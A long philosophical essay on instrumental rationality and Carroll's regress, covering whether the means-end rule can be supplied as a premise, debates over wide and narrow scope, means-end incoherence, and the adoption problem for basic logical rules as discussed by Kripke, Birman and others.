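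It is not obvious that Ann could exist. On many accounts, wanting to catch a train is at least partly a disposition to do what one believes will let one catch it. If so, an Ann with no such disposition doesn't really want to catch the train, and we can't give her a desire to comply with M/E either. But this doesn't help someone who hoped to give her the rule by giving her that desire. If desires come with a disposition to take means, her desire to catch the train is enough, and if they don't, adding a desire to comply with M/E won't lead her to act. Either way, it makes no difference that the second desire is about M/E.

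The argument also doesn't depend on Dreier's exact wording, which is open to counterexamples. In *Against All Reason?*, Finlay imagines a man who wants to give his wife a sapphire ring and can get one only by stealing it. A rule like M/E implies that he ought to steal it, when the sensible course is to give up on the ring. Finlay therefore works towards a version on which someone who intends an end, and believes that an act is necessary for it, ought either to intend the act or to stop intending the end. This version refers to intending rather than desiring because a person can value world peace without being required either to take a monstrous means to it or to stop valuing it.

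Suppose Ann intends to catch the 9:00 train and believes she must leave now to catch it, but lacks whatever would take her from these to an intention to leave. If we give her a further intention, to comply with Finlay's version of the rule, she is no more able to act on it than on the first. Even if she could act on it, she might not leave, and this makes the added intention less useful than it would be under a worse wording of the rule. Finlay's wording lets her comply equally well by giving up her plan to catch the train.

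A more serious challenge comes from an Ann who lacks only the means-end rule. Imagine that she never moves from a desire and a belief to an action, but that she reliably intends to do whatever she believes she ought to do. Philosophers call this second kind of coherence *enkrasia*, and *The Eclipse of Instrumental Rationality* lists it beside instrumental coherence as a standard example of what rationality requires. Now we tell this Ann M/E, and she believes us. She reasons as follows:

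1. Anyone who desires to ψ, and believes that by φ-ing she will ψ, ought to φ. (M/E, now a belief)
2. I desire to catch the 9:00 and believe that by leaving now I will catch it.
3. So I ought to leave now.

She then leaves because she is enkratic. The means-end principle has helped her as a premise, which Dreier's argument seemed to rule out.

The premise could help Ann only because she could already reason and act in two other ways. She used logic to get from lines 1 and 2 to line 3, and enkrasia to get from line 3 to leaving the house. She could not have received both of these as premises too. Similarly, in a formal logic with modus ponens, we can replace other rules with axioms, but we can't replace the last remaining rule with one. So an agent needs some rule that ends in action, but the regress doesn't show that it has to be the means-end rule.

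Humeans can reply that believing one ought to do something moves a person only if she also wants to do what she ought. On that view, the enkratic Ann was relying on the means-end rule all along, with "doing what I ought" as her end. This may be right, but it is a theory of motivation that we would need to defend separately. Without that theory, the means-end rule loses the unique position that Dreier gives it.

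### Brunero and Wieland on what the regress proves

Brunero (2005) argues against both Railton's and Dreier's accounts of how Carroll's paradox bears on instrumental rationality, and offers his own. He holds that instrumental rationality involves a higher-order commitment to combine willing an end with taking the necessary means. The commitment is "higher-order" because it is about these other attitudes and how they go together. Since it is a commitment to combine two elements, we can't add it to one of them. If we rewrite Ann's end as "catch the 9:00, and take the means to my ends", she still has to combine this longer end with the means.

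Brunero's account explains well why adding to the list never works, but it leaves open what the commitment consists of. The commitment supplies what Ann lacks only if it includes a readiness to combine the items on the list. The same is true of the favourable attitude that logical expressivists offer the Tortoise.

He also denies that the regress supports *instrumentalism*, the view that instrumental rationality is all there is to practical rationality. As Fehige puts it in *Instrumentalism*, the view is that we can choose means more or less rationally, but our ends themselves can't be more or less rational. *The Eclipse of Instrumental Rationality* describes instrumentalism as once common and gives Dreier as an example of someone who held it. Even if the means-end rule were indispensable, instrumentalism would not follow from the regress, because a rule can be indispensable without being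 the only one. Likewise, nobody concludes from Carroll's dialogue that modus ponens is all there is to being reasonable about what to believe.

Jollimore strengthens this point by comparing morality with science. Deduction and other formal methods need beliefs to work on, and a different kind of method has to supply them. Someone who rejects scientific findings need not be making a logical mistake. Jollimore thinks we might call this person unreasonable, but that calling him irrational would stretch the word, and that the same may be true of someone who rejects moral reasons. If the scientific evidence still gives the first person a reason to believe, moral considerations might likewise give the second a reason to act, even though he could ignore them without being incoherent.

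Jan Willem Wieland takes up Brunero's question in *What Carroll’s Tortoise Actually Proves* (2013), but asks it about rationality in general, which requires us to have certain attitudes given others that we have. He rejects two existing answers and defends a third. His other work on regresses helps to show where Dreier's argument could go wrong. Wieland (2010), in *Proto Regress Argument Schemas*, sets out a form of argument that starts with a problem and a proposed solution. It then adds the premise that the solution works only if we first solve another problem of a similar kind, from which it follows that there is always yet another problem to solve. In Ann's case:

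1. Problem: Ann has a desire and a belief about how to satisfy it, but does not act on them.
2. Solution: give her a desire to comply with M/E, and a belief about how to comply.
3. Extra premise: this works only if she first acts on the new desire and belief.

The argument depends on the extra premise. The premise is true of an Ann who acts on none of her desires, and she would have no more resources for solving the new problem than she had for the old one. It is also true of the dawdling Ann, but harmless, because she can act on the new desire straight away.

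Even when a regress of this form arises, it may not refute the proposed solution. Wieland (2011), in *Filling a Typical Gap in a Regress Argument*, identifies a gap in arguments that reject a solution because it generates a regress, and tries to fill it with different readings of the premise that states the problem. In Ann's case, "she wanted to follow through on her plans" can be a good answer if the problem is to explain why she left this morning. But it can't explain how anybody ever gets from wanting to doing, because acting on that desire is itself a case of getting from wanting to doing.

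### The rationalist charge

According to Finlay, rationalists such as Jean Hampton and Christine Korsgaard have argued that M/E threatens the Humean view itself. Instrumentalists think that a person ought to do what would best satisfy her desires, and that every requirement on her comes from those desires. But the requirement to take the means to one's ends seems to hold whatever one desires. So instrumentalists rely on at least one requirement that doesn't come from desire. Once they accept one command of reason, rationalists say, they have no principled ground for doubting that there could be others, including moral ones.

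A Humean might answer that everyone has a desire to take the means to their ends, perhaps because evolution gave it to us. Finlay objects that we could have lacked this desire, while the requirement does not seem to depend on whether we happen to have it. Dreier's regress also implies that this desire could not be what makes our other desires count, even if nobody could lack it.

Dreier in effect accepts the first half of the charge, that M/E does not rest on a desire, but resists the second. A desire can give someone a reason to follow moral rules but not M/E, so accepting M/E without a desire behind it does not commit him to accepting moral rules in the same way. Finlay rejects the charge from the start. He defends Hume's more radical position that there are no commands of reason at all, and argues that no version of the instrumental requirement is both possible to violate and evidently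 reasonable.

The regress shows that Ann cannot get from her desires and beliefs to action just by acquiring the means-end principle as another desire or belief. Something in her must already take her from what she wants and believes to what she does. This does not settle the dispute, because it shows how an agent has to work, not that the agent is under an obligation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions the possibility that instrumental coherence is only a standard of proper functioning, one that gives nobody a reason to meet it. An agent who failed to meet it would then be defective in the way that a heart that does not pump is defective, but would not have violated an obligation.

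To get from "Ann can't act on any of her desires without the means-end rule" to "Ann ought to follow it", we need a further premise, such as that she ought to be able to act on her desires. If that premise holds only because she wants to be able to, we are back at round 1 of the table. If it holds regardless of what she wants, then Ann ought to do something that doesn't rest on any of her desires, which contradicts the Humean claim that all reasons rest on desires.

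## The person who intends the end and skips the means

Cara intends to sit an exam in June. She has bought the textbooks, she revises every evening, and she has turned down a holiday in the same week as the exam. She knows that she can sit the exam only if she registers by midnight tonight. At eleven she has the form open, but she doesn't fill it in, and registration closes at midnight.

Dreier's Ann never gets from a desire to an action, so we wouldn't expect her to register for anything. But Cara registered for two exams last year and has taken the means to dozens of other ends today. If a combining rule is built into her, we have to explain why she didn't register this time, because a rule that always operated would have made her do so.

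A person can intend an end and skip the means without being mistaken about the facts. Hume thought that an intention can be criticized only when it rests on a false belief, and that even then the belief is what is unreasonable. John Broome's counterexample, retold in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is a man who knows that his hotel is on fire and that he can escape only through the open window. He intends to live and has no false beliefs, but he sits on the windowsill singing happily until the flames kill him. Rage, grief, depression or distraction can cause the same failure in more ordinary cases.

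### Is the case possible?

Many people who seem to skip a means are coherent. A dentist who intends to remove a tooth may know that this will hurt, but she needn't intend the pain for the tooth to come out. She does have to intend to use her instruments. A new doctoral student needn't yet intend to submit the final paperwork for her degree, because she can trust herself to intend it when the time comes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses such cases to show why the definition of means-end incoherence requires a person to believe that she must *intend* the means, and must intend it *now*. Joseph Raz has noted that opportunities for real incoherence may therefore be very rare.

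Brunero's *The Extended Theory of Instrumental Rationality and Means-Ends Coherence* describes a case these excuses don't cover. A man intends to swim in a race and believes that to do so he must intend to register. He has had both attitudes for a long time, and other people have pointed them out to him and given him time to reflect. Registration is about to close, so he can't put off the decision. He still doesn't intend to register. Let us suppose all this is true of Cara as well.

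Finlay and, more recently, Lee (2022) have defended the view that means-end incoherence is impossible, because anyone who doesn't intend the means doesn't intend the end. On this view, Cara no longer intends to sit the exam, and the combining rule never fails, since whenever it seems to have failed, the person no longer intends the end. But at half past eleven Cara is back at her desk revising, and she would be puzzled if a friend offered her the holiday again. Their view implies that she is revising for an exam she doesn't intend to sit. It seems more natural to say that she is taking some of the means to her end and skipping another.

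### Where to put the "ought"

If Cara can skip the means, we can ask what rule she breaks. Philosophers have two standard formulas:

- Narrow scope: If you intend E, and believe that you will do E only if you intend M, then you ought to intend M.
- Wide scope: You ought to make the following true: if you intend E, and believe that you will do E only if you intend M, then you intend M.

The "scope" is the part of the sentence that "ought" governs. Let I(E) mean that you intend the end E, I(M) that you intend the means M, and B that you have the belief about the means. Let O mean "you ought to make it true that". The narrow formula is (I(E) and B) → O(I(M)), and the wide formula is O((I(E) and B) → I(M)).

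The difference hardly matters for Cara, since registering would satisfy both, but it matters a great deal for a ruler who intends to stay in power and believes that he will do so only if he intends to kill his rival. By the narrow formula and modus ponens, he ought to intend to kill his rival. Philosophers call this *bootstrapping*, because his aim and belief alone have made murder something he ought to intend. Broome (2005), in *Have We Reason to Do as Rationality Requires?*, finds it incredible that we could give ourselves a reason to pursue an end just by adopting it.

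The wide formula doesn't have this result, because "ought" applies to the whole conditional and we can't use modus ponens to derive its consequent. The ruler can comply by intending the murder, giving up his intention to stay in power, or ceasing to believe that he must kill his rival to stay in power.

It can still follow that the ruler ought to intend the murder, however, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Problems for Wide-Scoping* explains. If he cannot change his aim or his belief, he can comply only by intending the murder. And if we ought to take whatever means are necessary to what we ought to do, he ought to intend it. Raz reaches a similar result without assuming that the ruler's aim or belief is fixed. He holds that a reason to do one of several things is a reason to do each of them, so a reason to be coherent would give the ruler some reason to intend the murder.

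Both arguments depend on a principle that passes reasons from one thing to another, which can be questioned. A man could end his hunger by eating a sandwich or by killing himself, but Broome denies that hunger gives him any reason to kill himself. Raz can reply that it does, and that this sounds odd only because other reasons vastly outweigh it. But a defender of the wide formula could then say the same about the ruler's reason to intend the murder. Rippon (2011) rejects Raz's kind of principle altogether, and argues that someone can have a reason to take the means if he has the end without having either a reason to take the means or a reason to drop the end. In *Defending the Wide-Scope Approach to Instrumental Reason*, Way argues that three of the main objections to the wide formula rest on an assumption about what sort of reasons support the requirement, and defends a version that does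 not make that assumption.

Another objection is that the wide formula treats the three ways of complying alike. Cara could comply by talking herself into believing that the exam board doesn't need her form, which seems less rational than registering or giving up the exam. I think the wide-scoper has a good answer, which is that a separate rule about evidence already forbids Cara to change that belief.

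The wide formula also shows that an agent can be coherent without having a combining rule. If an agent dropped each of its ends as soon as it learned that it would have to do something to achieve it, it would comply with the wide formula all its life and never do anything. It would lack the disposition to go from the end to the means, which Cara usually has. The wide formula implies that she went wrong at eleven o'clock, but it doesn't describe what normally gets her to fill in forms.

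### Korsgaard on rules that we can break

Kant's version of the means-end principle makes an exception for people over whom reason lacks decisive influence. Without that exception, the principle would rule out the possibility of someone like Cara, who intends an end but doesn't take the means. Kant also treats the principle as an imperative, which for him is a command to a will that can follow it or fail to. Korsgaard (2008) develops this thought in *The Normativity of Instrumental Reason*, an essay first published in 1997. If whatever Cara does shows what her end was, she can't fail to take the means to her ends, so the principle can't guide her.

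Korsgaard thinks that the empiricist tradition that comes from Hume can't explain how the instrumental principle guides us, and that the rationalist tradition can't explain how it motivates us. If it is simply a fact that Cara ought to take the means to her ends, she can know this fact and still ask why she should apply it to what she does now. In later work, Korsgaard compares the rationalist who answers by citing another such fact to Achilles adding another premise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy offers the rationalist the reply that someone who asks why she should act on facts about what she ought to do hasn't understood what those facts are. That may answer Cara's question, but it won't get her to register, since she could fully understand the facts and still leave the form blank.

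On Korsgaard's own account, willing an end means committing oneself to realizing it, and so prescribing the necessary means to oneself. Every agent with an end must therefore set herself this standard, but she can fail to meet it and still will the end. Cara, for example, has failed to do something she demanded of herself.

But people also have ends that they don't endorse. Suppose a man intends to have another drink although he sees nothing good about it. He probably hasn't prescribed the drink to himself. Yet if he knows that he must intend to go to the bar to get it, and doesn't intend to go, he is incoherent in the same way as Cara.

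Korsgaard's second argument is that if timidity, idleness or depression always diverted Cara from her ends, she would never really will anything. Different desires would move her at different times, and her will would be no different from whichever desire was strongest. This seems right about someone like Dreier's Ann. But as critics of Korsgaard have pointed out, Cara remains an agent after one missed registration, so the argument doesn't give her a reason to register tonight.

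Korsgaard also argues that the instrumental principle can't stand alone, because reason can require us to pursue our ends effectively only if it also requires us to have certain ends. This is appealing because Cara could otherwise satisfy the principle just by giving up the exam as soon as the form looked tedious, and every other end at the first inconvenience.

If means-end reasoning depends on there being required ends, as Korsgaard argues, that is a problem for instrumentalists, who don't recognise any. But it is hard to see how required ends help explain particular cases of incoherence. Kant compares a doctor who aims to cure a patient with a poisoner who aims to kill his victim. If each intends his end but not the necessary means, they seem to be incoherent in the same way, even though the poisoner's end is not required. Korsgaard could say that there need only be required ends somewhere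 in an agent's life. She would then have to explain how those other ends make the poisoner's failure to buy poison a failure of reason.

### A tendency that sometimes fails

According to a weaker kind of *constitutive view*, having an intention involves some tendency to take the means. A tendency can sometimes fail to show, as a fragile glass can survive a fall onto a carpet. This fits Cara well. She counts as intending to sit the exam because she generally does what she thinks it requires, including revising tonight, and something interfered when she came to the form.

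If this is right, the combining rule is built into any agent that has intentions, but only as a rule that works most of the time. The view doesn't specify how often an agent can fail before we should stop saying that it has intentions, and there may be no exact answer. It also doesn't imply that Cara did anything wrong, just as the fact that fragile things tend to break gives us no reason to criticize a glass that didn't.

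Raz (2005), in *The Myth of Instrumental Rationality*, denies that we need a special norm to criticize Cara. Wallace (2005), in *Comment on Raz*, summarises Raz's position as two claims. The first is that any reason Cara has to sit the exam is also a reason to do things that would help her sit it, so her reason to register comes from whatever makes the exam worth sitting. The second is that a tendency to take necessary means is one of several virtues that generally help people achieve what they set out to do.

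Raz supports this by looking at why people fail. In his example, a teacher believes that he ought to care about how well he teaches but doesn't care, which shows weakness in adopting ends. Another teacher cares, and believes that good teaching requires detailed comments on essays, but doesn't write them. Raz thinks both show the same weakness, and that we call it instrumental irrationality in the second case only because of where it appears. Similarly, the timidity that kept Cara from the form could have kept her from deciding to sit the exam.

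This is a good account of what causes such failures, but I doubt it shows there is only one standard. Tiredness makes people misspell words and add up bills wrongly, but we don't conclude that spelling and arithmetic have the same rules.

Raz can still say that something is wrong with Cara, because he treats coherence as a standard of proper functioning, though he doesn't think it is always worth meeting. If a man can't shake his intention to kill his boss, working out the means efficiently has no value. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the worry that such a standard can only be used to evaluate people, whereas incoherence seems to call for a response. If Cara noticed her position at eleven, she would feel some pressure to register or give up the exam, and a friend would advise her to do one or the other.

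Several philosophers have followed Raz in doing without a basic requirement of coherence. They hold that whenever someone is incoherent, she already ought not to have at least one of her attitudes, or some pattern among them. The ruler, for instance, ought not to intend to stay in power by such means. But a shopper choosing between two equally good cans of beans is neither required to intend to take the left one nor forbidden to. Likewise, it might be all right for Cara either to sit the exam in June or to skip it. Then she needn't be wrong to intend to sit it, and she has enough evidence for her belief that she must register. One reply is that her intention to sit the exam becomes pointless once she doesn't intend to register, and so isn't worth keeping.

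John Brunero criticizes this family of views in *Instrumental Rationality* (2020) and looks instead at what it would take for each of Cara's attitudes to succeed. Her belief succeeds if it is true, and her intention succeeds if she carries it out. If her belief about registering is true, her failure to intend to register guarantees that she won't sit the exam. So either her belief is false or she won't carry out her intention. This account identifies a problem with the combination but not which part she should change.

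### Could a rule about beliefs be enough?

All these accounts assume that Cara's failure is a practical one. *Cognitivists* about practical reason think that it is at bottom a failure to have coherent beliefs. They start from a claim about intention. On the strongest version, whose defenders include Gilbert Harman, David Velleman and Kieran Setiya, intending to do something involves believing that one will do it. So Cara has the first two of these beliefs and ought to arrive at the third:

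1. I will sit the exam. (part of intending to sit it)
2. If I will sit the exam, I intend to register. (her belief about the means)
3. I intend to register. (from 1 and 2, by modus ponens)

The requirement philosophers call *closure* says that anyone who believes P, and believes that if P then Q, must believe Q or give up one of the other two beliefs. Cara breaks this requirement if she believes lines 1 and 2 but not line 3. Giving up line 1 would mean no longer intending to sit the exam, and giving up line 2 would mean no longer believing that she must intend to register. These options match the ones the wide-scope formula allows, but they follow without any rule about action. If this worked, the rule that Cara failed to apply would be the same one that Carroll's Tortoise doesn't apply. Some rule would still have to be built in, but one rule would cover both belief and action.

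The philosopher Michael Bratman objects that line 3 is a belief about an intention, and that we can be wrong about what we intend. Cara might tell herself at eleven that she is going to register, believe it, and close the laptop without having formed any such intention. Her beliefs would be consistent, but she would still be incoherent. A cognitivist could reply that believing one intends something always amounts to intending it. That is hard to accept, since we make mistakes about our other attitudes. Setiya replies that having a false belief about one's own intentions is irrational. Bratman and Brunero answer that false beliefs aren't usually incoherent, so Setiya needs to explain why this one is.

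The starting claim about intention also has counterexamples. Bratman describes a man who intends to stop at a bookshop on his way home but doesn't believe he will, because he knows that once he is on his bicycle he tends to ride on without thinking. If he knows that stopping requires a further intention and doesn't form it, he is still as incoherent as anyone else who skips the means. Line 1 can't explain his incoherence, because he lacks the belief that he will stop.

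Wallace (2001), in *Normativity, Commitment, and Instrumental Reason*, gives a more cautious version, on which intending something requires only the belief that it is possible. As Brunero (2005), in *Two Approaches to Instrumental Rationality and Belief Consistency*, sets it out, an incoherent person such as Cara believes three things that can't all be true:

1. It is possible that I will sit the exam.
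2. This is possible only if I intend to register.
3. I do not intend to register.

Brunero first objects that Cara could remove the conflict just by ceasing to believe line 3, without intending to register. Wallace answers that people's beliefs about their intentions ordinarily match their intentions. But they match because the beliefs depend on the intentions. If Cara first had to believe that she intended to register, and only then formed the intention, her belief wouldn't be an attempt to represent accurately what she already intended. So the demand that she form the intention must have some other source.

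The word "possible" is also ambiguous. At eleven o'clock Cara could still fill in the form, so in one sense it is possible for her to sit the exam, and line 2 is false. Line 2 is true if "possible" means possible given her other intentions, but then there is no reason to think she believes line 1, since people who know they are incoherent intend things they know to be impossible in that sense.

Brunero's third objection is about people who don't notice what is missing. Alice intends to pass a test and knows that she must intend to study for it, but she has forgotten that she doesn't intend to study. She lacks the belief in line 3, so her beliefs may be consistent. Yet as Bratman says, we don't escape criticism "just by not noting the lacuna" in our plans. A cognitivist can say that rationality requires Alice to be aware of what she doesn't intend, at least when she believes that the intention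 is necessary for one of her ends. This would let him criticize her, but the requirement is suspiciously specific for a theory that was supposed to need only general rules about belief.

On a still weaker version, the claim is only that someone who intends to do something doesn't believe that she won't do it. Cara has excellent evidence that she doesn't intend to register, and she knows that she won't sit the exam unless she does. If she follows her evidence, she will conclude that she won't sit the exam, and on this version she thereby stops intending to. Oddly, then, the usual rules for revising beliefs lead her to give up the exam instead of registering. In following them, she takes her lack of an intention to register as a fact to reason from, although she could change it by deciding to register.

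Broome's alternative keeps the connection with logic but lets the reasoning end in an intention. Chris intends to buy a boat and believes that to do so he must borrow money, so he intends to borrow money. If he instead starts from the belief that he will buy a boat, ordinary reasoning leads him to believe that he will borrow money. The same logical relation between "Chris will buy a boat" and "Chris will borrow money" explains why both pieces of reasoning are correct. But to reach the intention to borrow, Chris must be able to reason from one intention to another, not only from one belief to another.

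Brunero prefers this to Wallace's account, though he thinks instrumental rationality takes more than having the right intentions. Chris might see no reason to borrow money, because it would put him too far into debt, but intend out of weakness to borrow it anyway. If he fails to conclude that he also has no reason to buy the boat, he has reasoned badly about means and ends, even though his intentions fit together.

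### Tenenbaum on reasoning from action to action

Sergio Tenenbaum's *Rational Powers in Action* (2020) moves the discussion from intentions to actions. In his theory, instrumental reasoning starts from the intentional pursuit of an end and concludes in the intentional pursuit of means. If someone is baking a cake and takes whipping eggs to be part of a sufficient way to bake it, the conclusion of their reasoning is the action of whipping the eggs. The theory also covers means that an agent thinks are sufficient but not necessary, which the usual requirement of means-end coherence leaves out.

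Brunero objects that the theory applies too late. A man who has decided to swim in tomorrow's race but has done nothing about it isn't yet pursuing anything, but he already seems irrational if he doesn't intend to register. Tenenbaum allows that actions can have gaps, as when the baker stops to check the cat, and that a gap can come at the beginning, so perhaps the swimmer began pursuing his end when he formed the intention. But if he never does anything further, there are no later steps to make this period a gap in an action. Brunero suggests that Tenenbaum let future intentions serve as starting points alongside actions, which would require only modest changes to the theory.

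Brunero is more doubtful about another of Tenenbaum's claims, that it is irrational to pursue an end while knowingly leaving out every sufficient means. Patty, who chairs a philosophy department, is trying to get permission to hire a logician. She knows that blackmailing the dean would work, but she refuses on principle and lobbies the hiring committee instead, unsure whether this will succeed. She knows of only one sufficient means and doesn't take it, yet she isn't irrational. She would be incoherent only if she thought she had to intend blackmail to get the hire.

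Tenenbaum can say that Patty's end should now be *trying* to get a hire, for which lobbying is sufficient. Brunero finds this an unnatural description of her reasoning, since she is after the hire itself. Redescribing her end this way also leaves out some conflicts that the theory should cover. Suppose that getting a hire would automatically put Patty on the hiring committee. She can't coherently aim both to get a hire and to stay off the committee, but she could easily stay off it while *trying* to get one.

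His last objection uses a second version of Patty, who could get the hire by walking over to the mathematics building to pick up some paperwork. She refuses because she has a phobia of the building, and lobbies the committee instead. If being unwilling to take a sufficient means were enough to make her end merely trying to get the hire, this Patty would be rational too, and Brunero thinks she plainly isn't. Unlike the first Patty, she has no good reason to refuse. So a rule that took agents from their ends to sufficient means would have to distinguish good refusals from bad ones, which can't be done just by knowing which means would work.

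## Harry, who is told a logical rule he cannot use

Cara normally takes the means to her ends, so a friend who reminds her about the form may well get her to register. But Dreier's Ann has never taken the means to any of her ends. Could a friend give her the rule she lacks by telling it to her?

The American philosopher Saul Kripke raised the same question about rules of logic in 1974, in a seminar at Princeton and a lecture at Pittsburgh. The lecture came out in 2024 as *The Question of Logic*. Kripke was arguing against W. V. Quine, who held that the laws of logic are statements in our theory of the world, which we can accept or give up in the light of experience, as we do the laws of physics. This suggests that we could first accept a new law of logic and then start reasoning by it. Kripke replied that we can't do this with some laws, because we would already have to reason by the law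 to make use of accepting it.

Romina Padró, who now publishes as Romina Birman, named this the *adoption problem*. *The Adoption Problem and the Epistemology of Logic* (Birman 2023) divides adoption into two phases. A person first accepts a basic logical principle and then, because of that acceptance, develops a practice of inferring in accordance with it.

### Harry and the lion

*Universal instantiation* is the rule that lets us infer "this is G" from "All Fs are G" and "this is an F". Birman imagines a man called Harry who has never made an inference of this kind. He is cooperative and believes what we tell him. He believes that all the animals in the film *Madagascar* talk, and that Alex the lion is an animal in the film, but he doesn't conclude that Alex talks. So we tell him that all universal statements imply each of their instances, and he believes that too.

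Devitt and Roberts (2023), in *Changing Our Logic*, set out the reasoning that Harry would need in order to use what we have told him:

1. All universal statements imply each of their instances. (what we told him)
2. "All the animals in the film talk" is a universal statement.
3. So "All the animals in the film talk" implies each of its instances.

Line 1 is about all universal statements, and line 3 is about one of them. To get to line 3, Harry has to make the kind of inference he never makes.

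Telling Harry line 3 ourselves wouldn't help, because line 3 is about each instance of the statement, and he still couldn't get from that to the instance about Alex. We could also tell him that if all the animals in the film talk, then Alex talks. If Harry can use modus ponens, he will now conclude that Alex talks. But he will need another conditional for the zebra, and another for the giraffe. We would be making his inferences for him one at a time, and he still wouldn't have the rule.

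Carroll's Tortoise fails to draw one conclusion, while Harry lacks a whole pattern of inference and is trying to acquire it. Harry also gets stuck at the first step, so his case doesn't depend on an endless list of premises.

Those who press the adoption problem claim that no argument starts from the premises Harry has, uses only the rules he has, and ends with the conclusion that Alex talks. As Fairbank and Hlobil (2025) explain in *The Adoption Problem in the Philosophy of Logic*, this is not a prediction about how Harry would react, so it could still be true if hearing the principle simply caused him to see that Alex talks. A pill or a blow to the head might also cause him to start instantiating, but he wouldn't then be doing it because of what the principle states.

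The same thing happens with modus ponens. Suppose that Harry can instantiate, but never goes from "P" and "if P then Q" to "Q". He believes that it is night, and that if it is night, it is dark. Fiore (2022), in *What the Adoption Problem Does Not Show*, sets out what he would have to do after we told him the rule:

1. Whatever statements P and Q may be, if you accept both "P" and "if P then Q", accept "Q". (what we told him)
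2. If you accept "It is night" and "If it is night, it is dark", accept "It is dark". (from 1, by instantiation)
3. You accept "It is night" and "If it is night, it is dark".
4. Accept "It is dark". (from 2 and 3, by modus ponens)

Harry gets as far as line 3. Line 2 is a conditional and line 3 is its "if" part, so he needs modus ponens to reach line 4.

### Which rules the problem covers

Birman states the problem as a dilemma about certain basic principles. A person who already infers in accordance with such a principle doesn't need to adopt it, and a person who doesn't infer that way can't adopt it.

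Finn (2019), in *The Adoption Problem and Anti-Exceptionalism about Logic*, explains why universal instantiation and modus ponens are among these principles. A rule of inference is general, because it covers every case of a certain kind, and conditional, because it specifies what to do *if* one is in such a case. Applying any rule therefore requires universal instantiation, to get from the general rule to the case at hand, and modus ponens, to get from the "if" part to the "then" part. So someone applying either of these two rules from a statement of it has to use the rule itself. Finn calls such rules self-governing.

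Finn adds that all other rules of inference are indirectly unadoptable, because we need these two to apply them. But this is a problem only for someone who lacks these two. Fiore imagines Carrie, who has both but has never used Addition, the rule that takes us from "P" to "P or Q". We persuade her to accept that, for any x and y, if she accepts x, she should accept "x or y". We then ask her whether it is true that her name is Carrie or 0 = 1. She applies the principle to "My name is Carrie", notes that she accepts that statement, and concludes that her name is Carrie or 0 = 1. She has used the principle as a premise to make a new kind of inference, so she has adopted Addition in Birman's sense.

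Carrie can also adopt rules that strike her as wrong. Her teacher tells her that anything follows from a contradiction, and she uses this rule on the teacher's authority, although it still seems odd to her. She can stop using a rule in a similar way. So Fiore grants that logic isn't just a set of further statements, but holds that, despite the adoption problem, we can sometimes change how we reason by accepting a principle and drawing its consequences.

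The dilemma also leaves out people who have part of a rule. Fiore's Barry instantiates universal statements only when they are about statements. From "All contradictions are false" he concludes that a particular contradiction is false, but from "All ravens are black" he concludes nothing about any raven. We tell him that if he accepts a universal statement, he should accept each of its instances. This principle is about statements, so Barry applies it to "All ravens are black" and accepts that the raven in front of him is black. According to Fiore, Cohnitz and Nicolai (2021) claim that someone with some form of modus ponens and a restricted form of instantiation can adopt any other logical principle. Fiore points out that Barry doesn't meet Birman's definition, because he had already made some inferences in accordance with universal instantiation. But he has clearly gained something from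 being told the rule, and Fiore calls this *weak adoption*.

Telling someone the rule of universal instantiation is useless if he has no ability to reason with it and unnecessary if he has the full ability, but it can help someone who has the right part of that ability.

### Must Harry infer from what we tell him?

Fairbank and Hlobil present the problem as four claims that can't all be true:

- To adopt a principle rationally, a person who can't yet infer in accordance with it has to start doing so in virtue of accepting it.
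- She can do this only by first making an inference in which the principle is a premise.
- For some principles, that first inference is an instance of the principle itself.
- A person can rationally adopt any logical principle.

Birman rejects the last claim, and Fairbank and Hlobil use the list to classify other responses by which claim they reject.

*Kripke, Quine, the ‘Adoption Problem’ and the Empirical Conception of Logic* (Boghossian and Wright 2024) questions whether Harry has to infer anything from the principle. Suppose a tennis player decides to come to the net on her first serve and stay back on her second. She can act on this policy throughout a match without stopping to infer what it requires. Perhaps a rule of inference can guide a person in the same direct way. Boghossian and Wright add that if inferring means being guided by a rule, at least some guidance must be direct. Otherwise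 each inference would require another, and making one would require making infinitely many.

They also ask why Harry must be able to instantiate *before* he hears the principle. Perhaps hearing it could give him that ability and, at the same time, the ability to see that the principle applies to the film.

I doubt that the tennis player example helps Harry. She can act on a general policy without a conscious inference, but she already knows how to apply general policies to particular serves. We would need an example of someone who can't apply general policies at all but is still guided by a general statement. The argument about infinitely many inferences shows that, if inference is rule-following, some people are guided directly by rules. It doesn't show that anyone can become guided this way just by accepting a statement.

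Boghossian and Wright don't think Harry can adopt the rule either, but their reason concerns what he understands by "all". Harry might look over a tray and correctly judge that all the biscuits on it are chocolate fingers, but his understanding of "all" doesn't lead him from that judgment to one about a particular biscuit. The principle we tell him also contains "all" or an equivalent word, which he can only understand in his own way. So what he accepts is not what we meant, and it doesn't direct him to infer anything new. If he does start instantiating, the statement must have triggered a change in what he means by "all". But if his "all" already committed him to the instances, he has only noticed a commitment he had before we spoke.

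This version of the problem doesn't assume that Harry must infer from the principle, or that he must already be able to instantiate. Boghossian and Wright think the problem may extend to all the standard logical words, including "or", because in their view we can't explain how such a basic word works without using it or an equivalent. Carrie's case makes me doubt that it extends that far. The statement of Addition that she accepts contains "or" only inside quotation marks, as part of the sentence she is to accept, so she could follow it without knowing what the word means.

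### A coach for Harry

Devitt and Roberts agree that accepting the principle isn't enough to make Harry instantiate, but they think the same is true of every skill. Psychologists distinguish *declarative knowledge*, knowing that something is so, from *procedural knowledge*, roughly knowing how to do something. An old mechanical calculator adds by rules built into its parts, though it contains no statement of them. A modern computer follows rules stored in its memory, but only because other rules, which it doesn't store, are built into its hardware. Devitt and Roberts think human skills, including reasoning, are probably more like the calculator.

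Their main example is the Fosbury Flop, in which a high jumper goes over the bar backwards. A beginner starts from a description of the jump, follows the instructions it yields, and repeats the jump until she can do it automatically. By then she may have forgotten the description.

One might expect Harry to be able to train himself in the same way. He could keep telling himself to infer an instance from some universal statement he believes. But then he would draw a mass of conclusions about things that don't interest him, and might fail to draw the ones he needs. To become a normal reasoner, he has to instantiate on the right occasions, so his instruction has to be more like this:

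- If I want to find out about a thing, and I believe that it is an F and that all Fs are G, infer that it is G.

This instruction is general and conditional, so to apply it to Alex's case, Harry would have to make an inference very close to the ones he can't make. Devitt and Roberts conclude, with some surprise, that he can't train himself.

Devitt and Roberts's solution is for Harry to hire a coach. The coach waits until Harry believes that all the animals in the film talk, believes that Alex is one of them, and wants to know about Alex. The coach then says, "Infer that Alex talks." Harry only has to do as he is told, since the coach has worked out what to infer and when. Devitt and Roberts expect that after many such examples Harry will make inferences of this kind without the coach. They count this as adoption because Harry hired the coach on the basis of accepting the principle.

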